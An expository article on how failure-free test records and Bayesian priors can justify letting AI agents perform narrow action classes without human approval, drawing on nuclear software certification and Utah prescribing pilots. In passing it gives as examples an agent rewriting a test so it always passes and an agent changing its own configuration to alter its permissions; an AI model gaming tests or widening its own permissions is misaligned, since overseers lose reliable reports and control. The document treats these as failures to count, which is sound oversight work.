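# Statistical failure-rate bounds for licensing autonomous systems to act without human approval

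## What it means to license an action class by its failure rate

In a pilot that Utah announced in January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions that doctors have written. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. After that, the system may send renewals on its own, and physicians review them only afterward.

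The choice of 250 raises the general question of how long a record without failures has to be before it justifies removing the human. Engineers who certify safety-critical software, such as the programs that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, have worked on a version of this question for decades. They answer it with a statistical failure-rate bound, which is a claim such as "this system fails on fewer than one occasion in a thousand", made at a stated level of confidence and derived from a run of operation without failures. Such a bound could in principle also justify letting an AI system act alone, in one narrow kind of action at a time.

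### The terms, applied to a software agent

Software agents that edit files and run commands on a user's behalf already work under rules about which actions need human approval. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway through which scientists let coding agents build and run large computations on shared clusters. By default, the agent may read logs and edit files inside the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before it writes anywhere else in the user's home directory or submits any computation to the cluster.

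An *action class* is a set of actions of one kind, such as editing test files or resubmitting a failed computation after a repair. A *licence* is permission to carry out actions in a stated class without a human approving each one. It covers only that class, so an agent licensed to edit test files still has to ask before it deletes a database.

A *demand* is one occasion on which the system must act correctly. The term suits protection systems, which sit idle until something in the plant requires them to act. For an agent, one demand is usually one action, and there may be a great many in a single afternoon.

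A *failure* is a demand on which the system does something that the licensing body has decided to count as wrong. The body has to make that decision before it counts failures. Suppose the agent rewrites a test so that it passes whatever the program does. This produces no error message but makes the test worthless, so a licence to edit test files surely has to treat it as a failure. Untidy formatting probably shouldn't count. If the agent stops and asks the user, the licensing body could reasonably treat the outcome as safe, although an agent that asked every time would make the licence pointless.

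The *oracle* is whatever decides whether an action failed: a test program, a measurement or a human reviewer. Oracles make mistakes. One of the recurring faults that Thareja and colleagues have catalogued is a build that reported success but produced an empty container (a packaged software environment). An oracle that checked only the build's status would have recorded it as a success.

The *probability of failure on demand*, written q, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from those it will receive in use. Nobody observes q directly. The *tolerance*, written ε, is the largest value of q that the licensing body will accept for the action class. If the agent edits test files 200 times a day and the body sets ε at one in a thousand, the body has accepted an average of up to one bad edit every five days. Testing cannot determine whether that rate is tolerable, because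 the answer depends on how much harm a bad edit does.

In practice, people often use a word instead of a number for ε. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), officials say their mandate is to judge whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief". Thareja and colleagues want evidence that an agent can act "reliably without human correction" before letting it do more alone. Neither "enough" nor "reliably" can be compared with a system's record until someone turns it into a number.

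### How a deterministic program can have a failure probability

A conventional program given the same input in the same state does the same thing every time, so it either has a fault or it doesn't, and it may seem odd to speak of its probability of failure. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall that about thirty years before they wrote, some software experts similarly argued that software fails "systematically" and that talk of its reliability was therefore meaningless.

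The reply, which they say most people in the field now accept, is that systematic failure means only this: a program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances recur. Nobody knows beforehand which circumstances those are, or when they will come up in use. The probability describes that ignorance. In symbols,

$$q = \sum_{d} p(d)\, f(d)$$

where d runs over the possible demands, p(d) is the chance that the next demand is d, and f(d) is 1 if the program fails on d and 0 if it doesn't. Nothing about f is random. All the chance sits in p.

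Suppose the agent's editing tool corrupts every file in an old character encoding and handles all other files perfectly. In a project where one file in 500 has that encoding and the agent's edits fall evenly across the files, q is 1/500. With the same tool, q is zero in a project with no such files and might be close to 1 in an archive from the 1990s. So q depends on both the system and the stream of demands it receives, and quoting a failure rate for an agent makes little sense without naming the work that produced it.

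An agent built on a language model usually adds randomness of its own, because the model samples its output and the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. In that case f(d) is the agent's probability of failing on demand d, a value between 0 and 1, and the sum is calculated as before.

### Uncertainty about events and uncertainty about q

Even someone who knew q exactly could not predict which edit will go wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this uncertainty about events aleatory and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which here means uncertainty about the value of q. More testing can reduce epistemic uncertainty, though it rarely eliminates it, and has no effect on aleatory uncertainty.

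Licensing decisions go wrong when people confuse an agent's observed record with its true failure rate, q. Suppose one agent has made 100,000 edits with 100 failures, and another has made 50 edits with none. An agent that fails on one edit in twenty would still get through 50 edits without a failure about 8 percent of the time, so the second agent's record doesn't rule out a failure rate that high. The first agent's q is almost certainly close to one in a thousand. A licensing body with a tolerance of one in 500 should license the first agent and keep monitoring the second.

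Bishop and colleagues give the example of a system that handles 4,602 test demands without a failure, a record long enough to be useful. Its assessor may then claim with 99 percent confidence that q is below one in a thousand. In the classical sense, confidence is how often claims reached this way would be right over repeated use. Bishop and colleagues instead read the figure as a probability about this one system, with only a 1 percent chance that q is any worse. That reading is more natural, but it also requires a probability distribution for q from before the test.

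The example explicitly assumes that the oracle is perfect and that each demand has the same probability of occurring in testing as in operation. If both assumptions hold, the only remaining doubt about q comes from the length of the run, and a longer run reduces it. A real assessor is not certain of either assumption, and Bishop and colleagues concede that this doubt is generally harder to quantify and is likely to involve expert judgement.

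For software agents, errors in the oracle that scores the actions may well create more doubt than a small sample does. If the oracle cannot recognise an empty container, scoring another 10,000 actions will raise the calculated confidence without providing any evidence about empty containers.

### Other grounds for letting a system act alone

A developer can sometimes justify dispensing with approval by proving that every action in a class obeys a rule, instead of showing that the failure rate is low. In the gateway that Thareja and colleagues built, each agent runs under the user's own account and credentials, so it has no privilege that the user lacks. Establishing this requires no record of past behaviour, and the guarantee holds from the agent's first action, provided the operating system enforces its permissions correctly. Testing every possible input gives an equally strong guarantee,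 but Bishop and colleagues think this is very rarely possible.

Rules capture only a small part of correctness. Before the gateway software replans the computation, it checks each workflow script an agent has edited for syntax errors and a readable set of input parameters, but a script can pass both checks and still average the wrong column.

An action class may also be licensed because its mistakes are judged to be small or easy to reverse. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, are wary of fully autonomous agents but allow that careful development may be justified in a closed environment that keeps the agent's actions from affecting the outside world. The exemption from approval for edits in project folders seems to rest on a similar judgement. Thareja and colleagues explain that writes elsewhere always need approval because an unprompted change to the agent's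 own configuration could alter its permissions. They set the boundary by how far damage could spread, without measuring how often the agent errs on either side of it.

According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), Utah has let Nolla Health use software to prescribe eight acne creams and gels, with physicians reviewing the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, defends this on the grounds that the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. That argument would hold even if the software picked the wrong cream fairly often. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says software that practises medicine alone must meet very high standards of performance, and he doubts that it can. Wenus is talking about the size of the harm and Whyte about how good the prescriber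 is, so they could agree on all the facts about the creams and still disagree.

Failure rates are useful where neither of these grounds applies, that is, where mistakes do some harm and nobody can write down in advance a rule that separates right actions from wrong ones. Resubmitting a repaired computation to a shared cluster is an example, because a bad repair wastes computing time and no simple check identifies a good one. Thareja and colleagues name this class as one that might move towards unattended operation if the evidence supports it. For each failed run, their gateway records whether the user asked the assistant for help, whether a re-run followed and how the re-run ended. It then prompts the user to report whether the suggestion fixed the problem. Thareja and colleagues had no such feedback to evaluate when they wrote.

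### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose a document much like a licence. They sort agents into five levels by the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the approver level, the agent plans and works alone, and turns to the user only for a blocker it cannot resolve, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs approval. At the observer level, the user can only watch the agent or switch it off.

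An *autonomy certificate* would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (the model, prompts and tools) and its working environment. A third party, perhaps a government institute or a non-profit organisation, would issue it. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, which is evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuer would run private evaluations before granting the certificate. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then has to apply again, perhaps by a faster route if the change is minor.

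Much of the certificate's design would suit a failure-rate licence, especially its tie to one specification and one environment. But the certificate limits only how autonomously an agent can act. An agent with an approver-level certificate has satisfied the issuer that it will not act more independently than that level allows. The certificate does not measure how often the agent's unapproved actions go wrong, or limit how often they may.

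Feng and colleagues sketch a method for evaluating autonomy that uses a success threshold, T, which resembles a tolerance. The evaluator chooses T and first runs the agent on benchmark tasks without help. An agent that reaches T on all the main tasks counts as observer-level. If it falls short, a standby user helps a little more in each round until it reaches T, and the evaluator assigns a level based on the help it needed. T sorts agents into levels, but Feng and colleagues do not derive it from the consequences of a failure, and a benchmark score is not a failure rate in actual use.

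The certificate also covers the whole agent, whereas a licence covers one action class. Their framework still allows the narrower permission, since they treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability and point out that a not very capable agent can work alone on simple, well-scoped tasks.

### The argument for a licence

A licensing body that relies on a clean record of N demands is relying on the following argument, which has six premises.

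1. The record is clean. The agent has met N demands from the action class, N is large enough for the chosen tolerance and confidence level, and the oracle has reported no failure.
2. The trials are independent. For a given q, the outcome of one action carries no information about the outcome of the next. Two hundred near-identical edits from one session would not count as two hundred trials.
3. The oracle judged the trials correctly. No failure among the N actions has passed as a success.
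4. The trials resemble future use. Each kind of demand came up in the record about as often as it will under the licence.

It follows, at the chosen confidence level, that q is no greater than ε for the system that produced the record.

5. The system stays the same. The model, prompts and tools that produced the record are the ones that will act under the licence.
6. The tolerance is low enough for the harm at stake. An agent that fails with probability ε, acting as often as this one will, does no more damage than the licensing body is prepared to accept.

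Therefore the licensing body may let the agent carry out the action class without a human approving each action.

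## The bound that a run without failures gives

The required length of a clean record depends on the tolerance ε and the confidence level 1−α. Suppose the trials are independent and an agent fails on each edit with probability q. It then completes N edits without a failure with probability (1−q)^N. An agent that fails on one edit in ten will complete 29 edits without a failure only 4.7 percent of the time. A licensing body that sees 29 clean edits can therefore rule out a failure rate of 10 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. This rule will wrongly clear fewer than one in twenty of the agents with a failure rate that high.

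Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, set this out as a hypothesis test. In effect, the assessor takes each possible value of q in turn and rejects it if a system with that failure rate would produce N clean demands with probability below α. The largest value that survives is the zero-failure bound. It satisfies

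$$(1-q)^N = \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 1-\alpha^{1/N}$$

To find how many clean demands a given tolerance requires, put ε in place of q and solve for N:

$$N = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

rounded up to a whole number.

| Tolerance ε | Clean demands at 95% confidence | Rule of three, 3/ε | Clean demands at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 90 |
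| 2% | 149 | 150 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 600 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 4,603 |

If the Utah pilot completed one renewal without a failure for each of its first 250 patients, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.2 percent at 95 percent confidence. For the 100 patients in the acne pilot, the bound would be about 3 percent.

The third column gives an approximation. When ε is small, ln(1−ε) is close to −ε, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996, so N is roughly 3/ε. Conversely, after N demands without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N. This is called the *rule of three*, and it errs slightly on the safe side. Doctors know it from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Another paper, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends the rule to surgeons in particular, some of whom were claiming zero mortality in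 their series of endoscopic operations.

The table also shows that lowering the tolerated failure probability adds many more trials than raising the confidence level. According to Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, showing that a failure probability is below 10^−x takes 3 × 10^x demands without a failure for 95 percent confidence and 4.6 × 10^x for 99 percent. Moving from 95 to 99 percent therefore takes about 50 percent more trials, whereas a tolerance ten times lower takes ten times as many.

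### Three numbers after ten clean trials

At 95 percent confidence, ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 25.9 percent. An agent that fails a quarter of the time would still pass all ten trials about 5.6 percent of the time, just above the 5 percent cutoff for rejecting that rate.

The 25.9 percent figure is an upper bound on q, not the chance that the eleventh action fails. Taneja and Weber (2026), who object in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* to letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals, warn against confusing the two and give two other numbers for comparison. The usual estimate of q is zero, because the agent failed in none of its ten trials. If every value of q between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the trials (a *uniform prior*), the chance that the next action fails is 1/12, or 8.3 percent. With the same prior, the chance after N clean trials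 is 1/(N+2).

An estimate of zero is useless for licensing, because it would be the same after ten trials as after ten thousand. The estimate of 1/12 is the one to use for betting on the next action, if one accepts the prior. The bound suits a decision to accept or refuse the agent, because it falls only as the record grows, so a short record counts against the agent.

The same feature makes the bound a poor estimate. Suppose one agent has had ten trials without a failure and another has failed 50 times in 1,000. Their bounds are 25.9 percent and a little over 6 percent. A licensing body is right to prefer the second agent's record, but it would be wrong to predict from the bounds that the first agent will make four times as many errors, because its bound is high mainly for lack of trials. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three partly for this reason.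 Decision makers who use the rule for one option and another method for the next make incoherent comparisons, and when they combine several such bounds, the result is more pessimistic than the 5 percent level they chose implies.

### Why 4,602 and not 4,603

The example from Bishop and colleagues uses 4,602 failure-free demands, one fewer than the table gives for the same claim. The difference arises because their reading of confidence requires a prior, and a uniform prior gives 4,602.

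After N clean demands, Bayes' rule weights each value of q by (1−q)^N, the probability of the record if that value were the true one. The probability that q is greater than ε is then

$$\int_\varepsilon^1 (N+1)(1-q)^N\,dq = (1-\varepsilon)^{N+1}$$

The exponent is N in the classical calculation and N+1 in this one, so the uniform prior has the same effect as one more demand without a failure. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, prove that the classical method always requires exactly one more demand than the Bayesian method, even when the record contains failures. With one failure, the classical method requires 6,636 demands in total and the Bayesian method 6,635.

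One demand more or less in 4,600 makes no practical difference, but with only ten trials the uniform prior lowers the 95 percent bound from 25.9 to 23.8 percent.

This near-agreement does not make the uniform prior neutral. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when no failures have been observed. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on values of q near 0 and 1. After ten trials without a failure, it gives a 1 in 22 chance that the next one fails, little more than half the figure from the uniform prior. A cautious assessor may choose a deliberately pessimistic prior instead of either.

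### The conditions in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, gives the rule-of-three version of the bound in an annex on software that already exists. Bishop and Povyakalo list the five conditions the standard attaches to it and explain how a nuclear protection system can satisfy them. All five correspond to premises of the argument for a licence.

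| Condition | Premise it supports | In a nuclear protection system |
|---|---|---|
| The test demands have the same distribution as the demands in operation | The trials resemble future use | Engineers run tests of each kind of plant incident in proportion to how often it occurs |
| Test runs are independent with respect to the cause of a failure | The trials are independent | The system resets after each shutdown, so the software always starts in the same state |
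| An adequate mechanism detects any failure | The oracle judges correctly | Every simulated incident should end in a shutdown, so the right response is easy to determine |
| There are more than 100 test cases | The record is long enough | The required failure probability calls for thousands of tests anyway |
| No test case fails | The record is clean | Engineers correct the software after a failure and test it again from scratch |

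A software agent is a harder case for at least two reasons. It usually carries its earlier conversation and edits from one action to the next without a reset, and an edit, unlike a shutdown, has no single correct outcome.

The minimum of 100 trials rules out a licence based on 29 or 59 clean ones. The standard may set this minimum because the annex uses the approximation q ≈ −ln α / N, which is less accurate for short records. But the approximation is still conservative for short records, because it overstates the bound. For 29 trials it gives 10.3 percent, while the exact bound is 9.8 percent. A bound calculated from 59 clean edits is therefore mathematically valid, but a body that granted a licence on that basis could not claim to be following the standard.

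The five conditions don't require the system to stay the same or the tolerance to fit the harm, but the standard covers both elsewhere. In the 2000 edition (IEC, 2000), operators may combine experience from several sites only if the software version is identical to the one they intend to use. The tolerance comes from the *safety integrity level*, a grade from 1 to 4 that the standard assigns to a safety function. Level 3 covers failure probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the annex specifies 30,000 demands without a failure for 95 percent confidence. That is enough to support a bound of 1 in 10,000, while 3,000 would be enough for 1 in 1,000.

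Ladkin and Littlewood find the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors have told Ladkin that a sizeable number of developers simply put their operating hours into the formula and conclude that their software qualifies. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that this generally won't work because the conditions don't hold. The condition on future use is easy to read too loosely. The standard requires the test demands to have the same distribution as the demands in operation, but its extra conditions for pooling experience from several sites require only a "similar" profile of inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that past and future inputs must have identical distributions, not just similar ones.

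Their example is a program that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The combination never occurs in the record that the maintainer hands over, but it occurs occasionally in the new application, and the program fails each time. The bound is wrong even though the two streams of inputs match in every other respect and most people would call them similar.

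In an October 2022 exchange about a draft of the standard's third edition, one correspondent reported that nearly everyone agreed the annex is not enough, but that there was much disagreement about what more to say. Jones (2022) replied in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* that hardly anyone does empirical research on software testing, so "we know practically nothing about the reliability of software".

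### What one failure costs

Even a good agent can easily fail a test that allows no failures. An agent that fails on 1 edit in 100 has a fifth of the failure rate that a 5 percent tolerance allows, yet it has only a 55 percent chance of completing 59 edits without a failure.

A licensing body can be more forgiving if it decides to be so in advance. Under a plan that allows one failure in N trials, an agent whose failure rate is exactly ε passes with probability

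$$(1-\varepsilon)^N + N\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{N-1}$$

The first term is the chance of no failures, and the second is the chance of exactly one. For a tolerance of 5 percent, their sum first drops below 5 percent at N = 93, so the plan needs 93 trials instead of 59 to keep the same protection against bad agents. In return, the agent that fails once in 100 edits now passes 76 percent of the time.

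The body has to choose its test plan before it sees any results. Suppose it plans for 59 edits without a failure, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 93 edits. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the tolerance can now pass either by completing the first 59 without a failure or by failing once among them and not again in the next 34. Its chance of passing rises from just under 5 percent to about 7.5 percent. Either plan would have kept that chance below 5 percent if the body had chosen it at the start.

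### Restarting the count

After a failure, the simplest rule is to set the count back to zero and wait for N successful trials in a row. This looks strict because the agent loses all credit for its earlier successes. Taneja and Weber use this rule in their system for approving agents' actions.

The average wait under this rule is easy to calculate. Write p for 1−q, the chance that one trial succeeds, and W_k for the average number of trials it takes to reach k successes in a row. An agent that has just reached k−1 in a row needs at least one more trial. If that trial fails, which happens with probability 1−p, the agent is back at zero with W_k still to go. So

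$$W_k = W_{k-1} + 1 + (1-p)\,W_k$$

which rearranges to W_k = (W_{k−1} + 1)/p. Starting from W_0 = 0 and applying this N times gives

$$W_N = \frac{1-p^N}{(1-p)\,p^N}$$

A 5 percent tolerance requires a run of N = 59 trials without a failure. On average, an agent that fails 1 percent of the time passes after about 81 trials, one that fails 5 percent of the time after about 392, and one that fails 10 percent of the time, twice the tolerance, after about 5,000. At 200 edits a day, the agent with the 10 percent failure rate would get its licence after about 25 days on average.

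Taneja and Weber apply the formula to an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the tolerance, and treat the wait as a burden on the people who must approve each action. The wait comes to six or seven times N. A more serious problem is that this agent can pass by starting again after each failure. Each attempt has a chance of just under 5 percent, and after 14 attempts the agent is as likely as not to have passed. With no limit on restarts, every agent that succeeds even occasionally will eventually pass, so the 95 percent guarantee no longer holds and passing is no evidence that an agent is good. The evidence is in the number of failures before the final run, which the rule discards.

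### Stopping rules that remember failures

Littlewood and Wright took up this problem after discussions about a nuclear reactor's protection system, for which the target was a failure probability below one in a thousand at 99 percent confidence. One proposal was to correct the fault after any failure, treat the software as completely new and repeat the same test. Its supporters thought this conservative because it disregarded the software's earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright reply that it also disregards the evidence from the failure itself. A failure early in the test may be a sign of poor workmanship or of a design too complex to get right, and either problem would remain after the repair.

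The first alternative keeps a running total of demands and failures and starts from a uniform prior. The test ends when the probability that the failure probability q is below one in a thousand reaches 99 percent. This takes 4,602 demands with no failure, 6,635 with one, 8,402 with two and 10,041 with three. If the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the software needs another 5,635 demands without a failure, more than the original test required. If it comes on the last demand of the original test, the software needs another 2,033.

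For the agent with a 5 percent tolerance at 95 percent confidence, the same method requires 58 demands with no failure or 92 with one. An agent that failed on its 10th edit would need another 82 without a failure, and one that failed on its 50th would need another 42. Unlike under the restart rule, an agent may never pass under this method. An agent that fails 10 percent of the time accumulates failures about twice as fast as the tolerance allows, so it will probably never pass unless it happens to have few failures early on.

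Littlewood and Wright prefer a second alternative, because they doubt that a bound on q is the right target. Someone who is 99 percent sure that q is below one in a thousand may be tempted to treat one in a thousand as the true value, which they call "dangerously misleading". There remains a 1 percent chance that q is higher, and the bound doesn't show how much higher. What the operator of a reactor wants to know is whether the system will get through its next demands. Under a uniform prior, the probability that a system with N clean demands gets through the next n is

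$$\frac{N+1}{N+n+1}$$

After 4,602 demands without a failure, the probability of no failure is 99 percent over the next 46 demands, 82 percent over the next 1,000, and about one half over the next 4,602. A failure-free record of any length gives roughly even odds of going as long again without a failure.

If the requirement is a 99 percent chance of getting through the next 46 demands, the software again needs 4,602 demands with no failure, but 9,229 with one failure and 13,855 with two. The total roughly doubles after the first failure because that failure doubles the chance of failing on the next demand, which is (j+1)/(N+2) after j failures in N demands. Even if the failure comes on the 4,602nd demand, the software needs 4,627 more demands without a failure. A failed test therefore always leads to a longer one, and Littlewood and Wright call the rule conservative in this sense.

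Both alternatives assume that a repair doesn't change q. Littlewood and Wright defend giving no credit for a corrected fault on the grounds that the little evidence they had suggested that the effects of single faults vary by several orders of magnitude and can be very small. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that could make the program. They admit that their rules don't account for this.

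The Bayesian calculation uses only the totals, so an assessor who accepts the prior can look at the record after every demand and stop whenever the target is met. An assessor who wants the classical guarantee, which limits how often bad agents pass, cannot do that and so has another reason to hesitate. For the agent with the 5 percent tolerance, the first alternative means planning for 58 clean edits and extending the test to 92 after a failure. That is nearly the same as the extension from 59 to 93, which raised the chance of passing to 7.5 percent, and every further extension raises it more.

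### Fixing the error rate over all attempts

The classical remedy is to divide α among the attempts so that the shares add up to no more than the total the body will accept. For a total of 5 percent, it could allow 2.5 percent for the first attempt, 1.25 percent for the second, and half the previous share for each one after that. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the first attempt requires 72 clean trials, the second 86 and the third 99. Each restart adds 13 or 14 trials. If the body sets the number of attempts at three, it can instead divide α equally and require 80 clean trials each time.

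This method also covers faulty repairs, which Littlewood and Wright had to leave out. Whatever the developer changes between attempts, an agent that is worse than the tolerance when an attempt begins has a chance of passing no greater than that attempt's share of α. The chance that any unfit version gets the licence is therefore at most the sum of the shares, or 5 percent. But nothing from a failed attempt carries over to the next one, however late the failure came. The body also has to count every attempt, including any that the developer abandoned after an early failure.

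Testing for several licences, like making several attempts at one, raises the chance of granting a licence wrongly. Taneja and Weber keep a separate count for each pair of a resource and an action class, such as edits to test files in one repository. They calculate that an operator with 100 such pairs, each tested at 95 percent confidence, should expect to license about five wrongly. Five is the worst case, since it assumes that the agent's true failure rate is at the tolerance in every pair. They suggest dividing the error rate among the pairs. For at most a 5 percent chance of even one wrong licence, each pair must be tested at an error rate of 0.05 percent. With a tolerance of 5 percent, each pair then needs 149 clean trials instead of 59.

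## Conservative priors and what earlier knowledge adds

The zero-failure bound depends only on an agent's record. For a tolerance of one in a thousand at 95 percent confidence, it requires 2,995 demands without a failure, whether a student built the agent last week or a team has analysed its editing tool line by line and its earlier versions ran for years without trouble. An assessor who knows about the design, the analysis or the earlier versions will want to take them into account, and Bayesian inference allows this through the prior.

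Bishop and colleagues point out that experts struggle to state even one or two points on such a prior, let alone the whole curve. The common advice is to fit a standard mathematical curve to whatever the expert can state. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, objects that this asks engineers to "pretend they know more than they do".

### How a convenient curve adds optimism

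Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that an agent fails on at most one edit in 10,000, and has no other opinion about its failure probability q. The usual prior for an unknown probability is a beta distribution, and the simplest decreasing one has the density b(1−q)^(b−1). Setting b to about 23,000 puts 90 percent of the belief below one in 10,000. But it also puts the probability that q exceeds one in 1,000 at about one in ten billion, though the assessor had no opinion about how far q might exceed one in 10,000. An assessor who adopts this prior could license the agent at a tolerance of one in 1,000 without a single trial.

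Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, explain why assuming a shape for the prior distribution is a bigger problem here than in most statistical work. A large data set with many failures would soon outweigh the prior's shape. With few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on that shape, and nobody has any evidence for it.

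Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Bishop and colleagues first presented in 2011, avoids choosing a curve. It has three steps:

1. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can defend, such as "90 percent sure that q is at most one in 10,000".
2. The assessor considers every prior that agrees with those beliefs, however odd its shape, and updates each one on the same record.
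3. The assessor reports the worst answer that any of them gives.

The method has to consider infinitely many priors, so it depends on theorems that identify the worst one. This prior is usually simple, with all its probability on two or three values of q, though nobody believes that q must be one of those values. The assessor's beliefs are the statements in the first step, and the worst prior is merely consistent with them.

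### Being 99 percent sure, with no record

Bishop and colleagues began with an informal argument they had seen in real safety cases. An expert is 99 percent sure that a system's failure probability is below 10^−5. To be safe, the expert claims only 10^−3, then treats that figure as certain in the calculations for the rest of the plant.

To test the argument, let the expert be sure with confidence 1−x that q is at most y, and ask for the highest probability that the next demand fails. That probability is the average of q over the prior. It is highest when the whole of the confidence 1−x sits exactly at y and the whole of the doubt x sits at q = 1, a system that always fails. The average is then

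$$(1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy$$

With x = 0.01 and y = 10^−5, this comes to 0.01001, so the expert can support only about 10^−2, ten times worse than the supposedly cautious 10^−3. Almost all of that figure comes from the 1 percent of doubt, and a stronger claim at the same confidence would hardly lower it. To support 10^−3 with a claim of 10^−4, an expert has to be 99.91 percent sure of the claim.

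Bishop and colleagues concede that this is too pessimistic to be of much practical use, but even a short record without failures lowers the bound considerably. An expert who is 99 percent sure that q is at most 0.0005 can support a bound of 0.0105 before any testing and 0.000573 after 50 demands without a failure. A system that always fails would have failed the first demand, so the worst case for the remaining 1 percent of belief moves from q = 1 to about q = 0.02. A system that fails on one demand in fifty has a 36 percent chance of completing 50 without a failure, and could still do considerable harm afterwards.

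More testing brings the figure closer to 0.0005 but never below it, because the expert said that q is probably *at most* 0.0005, and the worst prior puts all of that confidence at exactly 0.0005.

### A prior and a clean record together

A licensing body wants to know how sure it can be that q is no greater than its tolerance ε. Suppose that before the trials the assessor has confidence θ that q is at most a lower value q₀, and that the agent then completes N demands without a failure. Zhao and colleagues proved which prior consistent with that initial confidence leaves the assessor least sure that q is at most ε.

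It helps to imagine a critic who may move the assessor's belief around as long as a share θ of it stays at or below q₀. The critic wants the final confidence to be as low as possible. A clean record favours low values of q, so the critic puts the whole of θ at q₀, where the record does it least good. The remaining 1−θ goes just above ε, because an agent there breaches the tolerance but has the best chance, among all agents that do, of producing a clean record. Nothing goes between q₀ and ε, since belief there would support the claim. The worst-case confidence that q is at most ε is then

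$$\frac{\theta(1-q_0)^N}{\theta(1-q_0)^N + (1-\theta)(1-\varepsilon)^N}$$

For a target confidence c, the number of clean trials required is

$$N = \frac{\ln\!\left[\dfrac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}\right]}{\ln\!\left[\dfrac{1-q_0}{1-\varepsilon}\right]}$$

rounded up, or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows the result for a tolerance of one in a thousand and a target of 95 percent. Without a prior, the zero-failure bound requires 2,995.

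| Prior confidence θ that q is at most q₀ | q₀ = 0 | q₀ = 1 in 10,000 | q₀ = 5 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,140 | 5,710 | 10,276 |
| 50% | 2,943 | 3,270 | 5,885 |
| 80% | 1,558 | 1,731 | 3,114 |
| 90% | 747 | 830 | 1,494 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assessor who is 90 percent sure before testing that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 needs 830 trials without a failure, a little over a quarter of what the zero-failure bound requires. An assessor who is only 50 percent sure needs 3,270, which is more than the zero-failure bound requires. The two methods require the same number of trials when this prior confidence, θ, is about 56 percent, though 95 percent has a different meaning in each method.

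In the bottom row, the assessor is already 95 percent sure that q is at most one in 10,000, and therefore at least 95 percent sure that it is at most one in a thousand. This meets the target with no trials, so the licence rests entirely on the prior. A body that wants the trial record to affect its decision should set a minimum number of trials whatever the value of θ.

The number of clean trials needed also depends on the gap between q₀ and ε. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that q is at most 9 in 10,000 needs nearly 7,500 clean trials, because it takes a very long record to distinguish a failure rate of 9 in 10,000 from one of 10 in 10,000. If the body wants an ε below q₀, no record is long enough, because the critic can leave all of θ at q₀, which is above the tolerance.

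### Belief that there are no faults at all

That limit disappears if the assessor gives some probability to q being exactly zero. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that a program has no faults needs 747 clean trials to support a tolerance of one in a thousand, not many fewer than 830. But the same assessor can support a tolerance of one in 100,000 with about 75,000 clean trials. An assessor with 90 percent confidence in a bound of one in 10,000 could not support that tolerance with any number of trials.

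Bishop and colleagues think real experts would find it easier to defend a belief that a program may be perfect than a belief that it is imperfect but very unlikely to fail, even though the first sounds less cautious. An expert can argue that the designers may well have got a program completely right because its task is very simple, they kept the design simple, and part of it was formally verified. It is much harder to argue that a program is too complex to be correct but that its failure probability is almost certainly tiny.

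Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, build a theory of certification on this idea. Aviation standards require extensive checks of a program's requirements and code, and those checks don't measure a failure rate. Rushby and colleagues propose that the checks increase confidence that the program has no faults. Write π for that confidence and q_f for the failure probability if the program does have faults. The probability of getting through n independent demands without a failure is

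$$\pi + (1-\pi)(1-q_f)^n$$

The first term doesn't shrink as n grows. If π is 0.99, the chance that no aircraft of a given type ever suffers a catastrophic software failure is at least 99 percent, even over hundreds of millions of flights. No feasible amount of flight testing alone could show that.

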